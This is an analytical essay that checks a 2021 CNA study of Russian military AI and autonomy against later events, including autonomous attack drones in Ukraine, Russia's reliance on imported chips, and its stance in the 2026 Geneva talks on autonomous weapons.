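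The ARF and the company Android Technology were building the Marker, an armed ground robot for testing new technologies. A soldier could designate a target for it with his own weapon, and it was to carry small drones for reconnaissance and attack. Oleg Martyanov, who led the ARF's robotics centre, described five Markers sharing information and carrying out a task by themselves. He ultimately wanted to teach the robot to act independently at a great distance from its operator. CNA concluded that Russia did not yet seem able to produce the fully autonomous vehicles the ARF imagined, although the army was setting up an experimental unit with armed robots.

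A swarm is a group of robots that solve a problem collectively, as birds do in a flock. Drones that fly in the same area but have separate operators are not a swarm. TASS reported that the army had used a "swarm of drones" during the Kavkaz-2020 exercise, when it pooled several types, including the Forpost, Orlan-10 and Eleron-3, into one group. TASS did not say how many drones took part or whether they coordinated, so CNA could not tell if this was a swarm. CNA had the same doubt about a planned group of submarine-hunting drones, which Izvestia described as "several hunters" working in one network.

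### Russia's position on autonomous weapons talks

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Russia attended every meeting until September 2020, when it stayed away after trying to postpone the session until 2021. It opposed any new binding rules. Its diplomats argued that talks would make little progress without an agreed definition, and that a ban could restrict useful civilian technology. They also said existing humanitarian law was sufficient and the talks were premature because such weapons did not yet exist.

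The argument about definitions had some merit, but Russia had not settled them even for its own military, and Edmonds and colleagues say it had contributed nothing constructive to the talks.

Critics called Russia hypocritical for describing autonomous weapons as non-existent while Russian companies were developing them. CNA's findings partly support the Russian claim, because its researchers did not think Russia could yet build the fully autonomous vehicles it wanted. But that is a poor reason to delay negotiations, because governments would probably find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies had bought it.

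Russia endorsed "meaningful human control" as a possible point of agreement, although the CNA team doubted states could agree on what "meaningful" meant. The United States also opposed binding rules, but the team thought Russia alone was unwilling to cooperate even on definitions. That judgment seems slightly too strong, since Russia had attended the talks for six years and submitted papers in 2017 and 2020. The team expected Russia to keep opposing limits as long as autonomous systems remained a budget priority.

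### The catalogue and the figure of 150 systems

Appendix D lists the military systems covered by the study. Edmonds and colleagues included any system that reports linked to AI or autonomy, because they wanted to capture the full range of possible Russian work. They warned that reports often claimed "AI components" with little or no further detail.

One example is the POM-3 anti-personnel mine, made by a research institute within Rostec, whose head said the mine could distinguish a soldier from a civilian such as a farmer. A seismic sensor in the ground picks up footsteps, and an algorithm compares them with the patterns made by a soldier carrying equipment and by a civilian. If the result indicates a threat within range, the mine throws its warhead 1 to 1.5 metres into the air, where it explodes with a reported lethal radius of 12 metres.

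The team was unsure whether the mine involved AI at all, because sea mines already used recordings of ships to recognise their targets. It also could not tell what assumptions would be needed to sort people into classes. This is a serious problem, since a hiker with a heavy rucksack may walk much like a soldier with a pack. One of the two articles the team cites has a much weaker claim in its headline, that such mines can tell humans from animals. Appendix D, however, lists the mine simply as a "fielded prototype" with "autonomous target identification and activation", and does not mention the team's doubts.

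Lieutenant General Groen gave Tadjdeh a figure of more than 150 "AI-enabled military systems", which matches the length of this catalogue. Appendix D lists 150 systems in 151 entries, because the Surface sea mine appears twice. The team assigned each entry a stage of development, based on announcements by manufacturers, military personnel and journalists. The table below counts all 151 entries and places any that span two stages in the earlier one.

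| Stage in Appendix D | What it means | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | An organisation has announced research and development | 13 |
| Development prototype | An organisation has announced a prototype in field tests | 68 |
| Fielded prototype | A limited number of prototypes are in more rigorous tests | 38 |
| Scaled production | The military has accepted the system, which is entering production | 32 |

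Groen said the systems were in various stages of development, but only about a fifth had reached production. The term "fielded prototype" is easy to misread because it refers to a system still in testing.

"AI-enabled" is the more misleading part of his description. Only 12 entries mention AI, neural networks or self-learning in the column describing the system's AI or autonomy. Two of those 12 were in production, the Su-57 fighter and a ZALA drone for reconnaissance and cargo. Many others are ordinary reconnaissance drones, and one underwater vehicle is listed as remotely operated. Some are not obviously military, such as a drone for rescuing people from burning buildings and another for oil and gas companies.

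Few of the 32 entries in production were armed robots. Twenty-three were uncrewed vehicles, and the team lists a combat role for only two of them, the Orion drone and the Uran-9 ground robot. A third, the Volk robot, was for guarding nuclear missile units. Most of the rest did reconnaissance, mine clearing or engineering work.

The stage of development can also refer to the vehicle instead of its autonomy. The study lists the Kamaz truck as in scaled production, but the longer description is of a self-driving version that a university was still developing. That version had covered just over 3,000 kilometres on the university's grounds and still had a driver. The study lists the Poseidon as a "fielded prototype" in Appendix D but as "in development" in the military chapter.

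The catalogue in Appendix D also omits the S-500 air defence system and the Avangard, which the team describes elsewhere in the study. Three models of the Granat drone share a single entry. The Paladin and Udar ground robots are listed separately, though the team was unsure whether they were the same project. The total of 150 therefore depends partly on how the team divided up the list.

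## The study's judgements against events, 2021 to December 2026

Press coverage in 2021 was more alarming than the study. O'Connor's Newsweek headline described Russia building an army of robot weapons with help from Chinese AI. Tadjdeh wrote that the weapons "could one day threaten the United States". Edmonds and colleagues had listed few armed robots in production, and most of the Chinese activity they described was Huawei's commercial work. Just before the study came out, Freedberg (2021) reported in *Inside Russia's Robot Army* Bendett's calmer view that Russia was building neither fake robots for propaganda nor the Terminator. Bendett also thought Russia faced many of the same technical problems as the United States, on a much tighter budget.

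Artiom Hildebrandt, a security researcher at the University of Bonn, reviewed the study in German for the journal SIRIUS and called it a comprehensive overview. His one reservation was that it relied on limited information, because Russia's leaders usually do not disclose how far their military AI has progressed. He did not dispute any particular finding. In his summary, networked AI systems were meant to replace people almost completely at every level of command. This goes further than the study itself, since according to the study Putin and several officers wanted people to stay in control.

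### CNA's second look in September 2022

Russia's foreign ties in AI were still growing a few months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The October 2021 issue of *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, the CNA team's newsletter, reported that the mobile operator MTS had announced a $100 million fund for AI startups. The first $10 million went to Kneron, a chip maker in San Diego, and MTS gained exclusive rights to supply Kneron's AI chip in Russia. Cognitive Pilot, which makes control systems for farm machinery, was opening an American subsidiary, and Samsung was expanding its courses.

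Most of Russia's partnerships ended within months of the invasion, according to a short document that the CNA analysts published in September 2022. American, European and South Korean sanctions made joint work on AI largely impossible, and MIT and Samsung withdrew. China imposed no sanctions, but Huawei also withdrew, partly because it feared American penalties for trading with Russia. The analysts cited few sources and presented the document as their own reflections, so it is best read as informed opinion.

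They found that reconnaissance drones had helped Russian artillery find targets, but that Ukrainian defences had destroyed so many that coverage had gaps. Russia also had a serious shortage of long-range strike drones and might be turning to Iran for them. Its soldiers relied on small commercial quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI, and volunteers often supplied them. Russia used ground robots only here and there, to clear mines, and the analysts noted a lack of armed ones.

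The analysts had not identified any use of AI by Russian forces in Ukraine. They cautioned that AI is hard to spot because it usually leaves no visible signs. Either a skilled pilot or software can steer a drone into a truck, and a photograph of the drone's wings and camera doesn't show which did. To tell, an outside observer needs to examine the drone's electronics, or at least see several flights that no pilot could have controlled.

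The analysts called the outlook for AI and autonomy in Russia "bleak". They thought sanctions and emigration had made the prospects they described in 2021 even worse, and that sanctions would have a lasting effect on Russia's ability to develop and field AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

### What AI does in Russian drones

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024), where Bendett is an adjunct fellow, still thought that Russian statements about military AI probably exaggerated what the military could do. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, described the Russian and Ukrainian armies as racing to automate targeting, partly to get around electronic jamming.

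Both sides have adopted one narrow use of AI at scale. An operator chooses a target, then machine vision locks on to it and steers the drone through the last part of the attack. This helps when jamming cuts the link between drone and operator near the target. Because a human selects the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definition. Russia has also added AI to larger drones. One example is a Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, fitted with a camera and an AI module, which Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* dates to June 2025.

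The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, appears to go further. Ukrainian military intelligence examined one and concluded that it could find and select targets in flight, according to CUAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI guided Russian drone built with foreign components*. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Bondar (2026) judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. She based this on intercepted V2Us, which lacked the communication parts an operator would need but carried enough computing power to run AI software. They also flew where jamming should have stopped them, and coordinated in groups by recognising one another's markings. That is closer to a real swarm than the pooled drones of the 2020 Kavkaz exercise, which CNA could not classify.

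The best-documented attack came on 6 July 2026, when a small Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times investigated it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings. Ukrainian experts said the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The data on its minicomputer was not encrypted, so the experts could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and the code that they said determined which kinds of object it would attack.

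The missing antenna makes it very unlikely that anyone was steering the drone, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The claim that it chose a target depends on a description of its code by Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computing modules in two other drones from the attacks, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Bondar told the newspaper that the Nvidia chips were the best evidence so far that Russia was experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Tu.no also reports that the drone hit a wall and that its debris killed the victims, so the attack is poor evidence that the system was accurate.

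People also still made part of the decision. Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, then look for something it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. The operator chose the target if that means the petrol station, but the drone chose it if that means the tank. The American definitions don't settle this, because they allow an operator to select a group of targets but don't specify how loosely the operator may describe the group. Whichever label applies, nobody could check what was next to the tanks or call off the attack once the drone had left.

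Several outlets called the attack a first, but Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, wrote only that it "may be" Russia's first use of a drone that relied entirely on onboard AI to find its target and detonate. Three months earlier, Bondar had reported that Russia was persisting with the V2U despite civilian casualties. The July attack is therefore better described as the first that journalists documented in detail.

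Fully autonomous drones were still rare in 2026. Ukraine said Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine was running similar tests in Crimea. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote that they did not yet dominate the battlefield, but thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands could be operating within a few years.

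Russia also made progress with command software, the priority that Edmonds and colleagues stressed most in 2021. After trials in late 2025, the military began giving front-line units a system called Svod. In *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reposted by the Dominican Republic Post, Marina Miron of King's College London explained how such systems work. A drone detects something, the software places it on a live map, and the nearest artillery unit gets a notification. This can cut the time from detection to attack to a few minutes. Both sides claim a commander still picks from the options the software offers. Miron said it was impossible to find out how far that was true, and that commanders under pressure often do what the AI suggests.

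Svod fits the Russian military's 2021 aims better than it fits the plan for achieving them, which was to build a single, comprehensive system. By 2026 the military no longer gave priority to building that system, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026).

### Factories and foreign parts

The judgement that Russian industry made good prototypes but was poor at serial production has held up poorly, at least for cheap drones. Russia received its first Iranian Shaheds in mid-August 2022, was using them in Ukraine a month later, and then built its own versions under the name Geran. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes parallel factories running competing design programmes, with engineers adopting improvised battlefield changes as standard parts. CSIS thinks the United States is not organised to match this. In 2022, CNA's analysts expected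 sanctions to prolong Russia's problems in acquiring useful combat drones. The shortage was real, but they underestimated how quickly Russia could fill it.

The Molniya drone, by contrast, began with civilian engineers and volunteers working at "garage" level, according to Bondar. The state paid to standardise and mass-produce it only after soldiers had found that it worked. This route avoided the rent-seeking that Edmonds and colleagues had feared from large state companies. The Lancet, a loitering munition that Russia had tested in Syria before 2021, also became a regular weapon. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, had enough data on its strikes to use as evidence that shortages had pushed America's adversaries towards more lethal uses of AI.

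A draft state strategy sets a target of about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, for a sector that the government presents largely as civilian. These targets may not be met, as earlier plans were not when ministries failed to spend their digital budgets in 2019 and 2020. The evidence from the Geran and the Molniya is stronger because Ukrainians have been counting and dismantling those drones.

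The 2021 study was right that Russia depended on imported electronics, and the war has not changed that. Bondar analysed 705 parts relevant to AI, including processors, memory and sensors, found in Russian uncrewed systems. More than half were from companies based in the United States. These companies accounted for 69 percent of the memory, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent of all the parts.

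That last figure understates China's role. Bondar counted each part under the country where its company has its headquarters, but the part may have been made or sold elsewhere. The V2U that Ukrainian intelligence examined had a Chinese minicomputer with an American processor. CSIS also reports that Geran builders use commercial electronics from Chinese markets, and a count of AI parts would leave out many of these.

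Export controls have had little effect on this trade because the drones need so little computing power. The minicomputers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia told the New York Times that it does not sell them in Russia and that they have many uses. They are easy to find through resellers, as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also notes. This weakens one objection to the analogy between military AI and cyber operations, because the processor that every autonomous drone needs turned out to be cheap and hard to control. The objection still holds for training large models.

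### Strategy, models and people

Russia updated its national AI strategy in February 2024. According to Bondar, the strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and does not present Russia as a competitor in frontier research. However, its 2030 targets are large compared with where Russia started.

| Measure | Starting level | Target for 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| National computing capacity, exaflops | 0.073 | 1 | 14 times |
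| AI specialists graduating each year | 3,048 (2022) | 15,500 | 5 times |
| AI services market, billion rubles a year | 12 (2022) | 60 | 5 times |
| Corporate investment in AI, billion rubles a year | 123 | 850 | 7 times |

In November 2025, Putin called for a national headquarters above the ministries to direct the use of AI. He also insisted that defence and the security services rely only on AI developed in Russia. But Bondar found that Russian developers were building applications for both government and military use on foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, such as Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Some Russians used foreign AI services more directly. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, cites a report by the American company Anthropic that Russian operators were handing entire espionage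 and weapons workflows to AI agents.

All this supports the 2021 judgement that Russia would follow the leaders in AI instead of producing breakthroughs. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, also describes Russia's AI sector as lagging despite Russian leaders' calls for more ambitious military use. Following the leaders in AI has become easier since 2021, because a Russian team can now download a capable model instead of having to rebuild one from published papers.

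The other half of the judgement, that Russia could become a global leader in turning AI into weapons, has partly come true. Dubow argues that Russia has found a niche as a leader in applying machine learning to war, and Bondar likewise describes a country that has given up on frontier AI and concentrated on practical uses. Bondar's evidence from captured drones is new, but her report came from a CSIS centre whose director had held a similar view for years. Gregory Allen, who was the director in May 2025 according to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), had supplied the cyber analogy to the 2021 study when he worked at the Pentagon.

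Ukraine's record weakens any claim that Russia leads, because Ukraine has fielded similar drones in the same war and was testing its own autonomous ones in the summer of 2026. Comparing Russia with the United States and China is harder, since neither has fought a war of this kind. Russia is certainly among the first countries to use such weapons, but the evidence does not put it clearly ahead.

Edmonds and colleagues were right about the loss of talent and, if anything, understated it. The analysts wrote in 2022 that the war had made emigration far worse, and that tax breaks and cheap mortgages for IT workers had not stopped it. The government and industry were considering reviving a Soviet rule that would require state-funded graduates to work at assigned organisations for three years. Dubow adds that Russian academics had already lost contact with foreign colleagues after Russia seized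 Crimea in 2014, just as modern AI was beginning to advance rapidly.

Emigration harmed Russia's weapons development less than one might have expected. A small team can make a drone that recognises a propane tank by adapting existing software, without a national research community. Russia also found skilled people outside the institutions that CNA had mapped. Bondar credits private drone schools with spreading new equipment quickly, because their instructors let operators test it at length and passed the operators' complaints to the engineers. In 2021 the defence ministry had begun training commanders of uncrewed aviation units in a five-year course at a single military academy.

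Russia's benefits from foreign partners changed more suddenly than anything else the study described. Formal cooperation with the West and South Korea collapsed. Russian developers lost joint laboratories and visiting lecturers but kept access to foreign models and, through resellers, foreign chips. China made up some of what Russia lost, as the analysts had expected.

The analysts' "bleak" verdict of 2022 holds for research, international cooperation and the commercial sector, but it was wrong about weapons. They assumed that a country needs a healthy technology sector to field useful military AI, which was reasonable when nobody had found any AI in Russian drones.

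### The plans with dates

Deliveries of the Okhotnik, the heavy stealth drone, were due to begin in 2024. At least one reached the war, where a Russian fighter shot it down over the Donetsk region in October 2024, apparently after its operators had lost control of it. This loss does not show that regular deliveries had begun. The long-range strikes the military wanted from such drones have come largely from the much cheaper Shahed and Geran, though it may still want the Okhotnik for other work, such as flying with crewed fighters.

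The army planned to equip every electronic warfare brigade with the Bylina by 2025. That deadline has passed, but it is unclear whether the army met it. Confirming this would take delivery records or sightings from each brigade.

The defence ministry did carry out one smaller plan, officially creating its promised AI department in August 2022. The department was meant to coordinate research across the ministry, its institutes and the arms companies, yet several of the most successful drones began outside that system.

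### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Edmonds and colleagues expected Russia to keep opposing limits on autonomous weapons, and it has. States met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day, and Arete News blamed Russia for the delay in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a new protocol within a year. According to Kommersant, Russia, the United States, Israel and others called such demands premature and excessive.

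The conference worked by consensus, so a single country could block the result. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final document. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. They put off the main question until 2028.

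The 2021 team saw Russia as uniquely uncooperative. In 2026 Russia was still more obstructive than the United States, but it had American support on the main point. Its position had become harder to defend. Russian diplomats used to say that talks were premature because autonomous weapons did not exist, but by November 2026 Ukrainian investigators had spent months taking apart Russian drones that appeared to choose their own targets.
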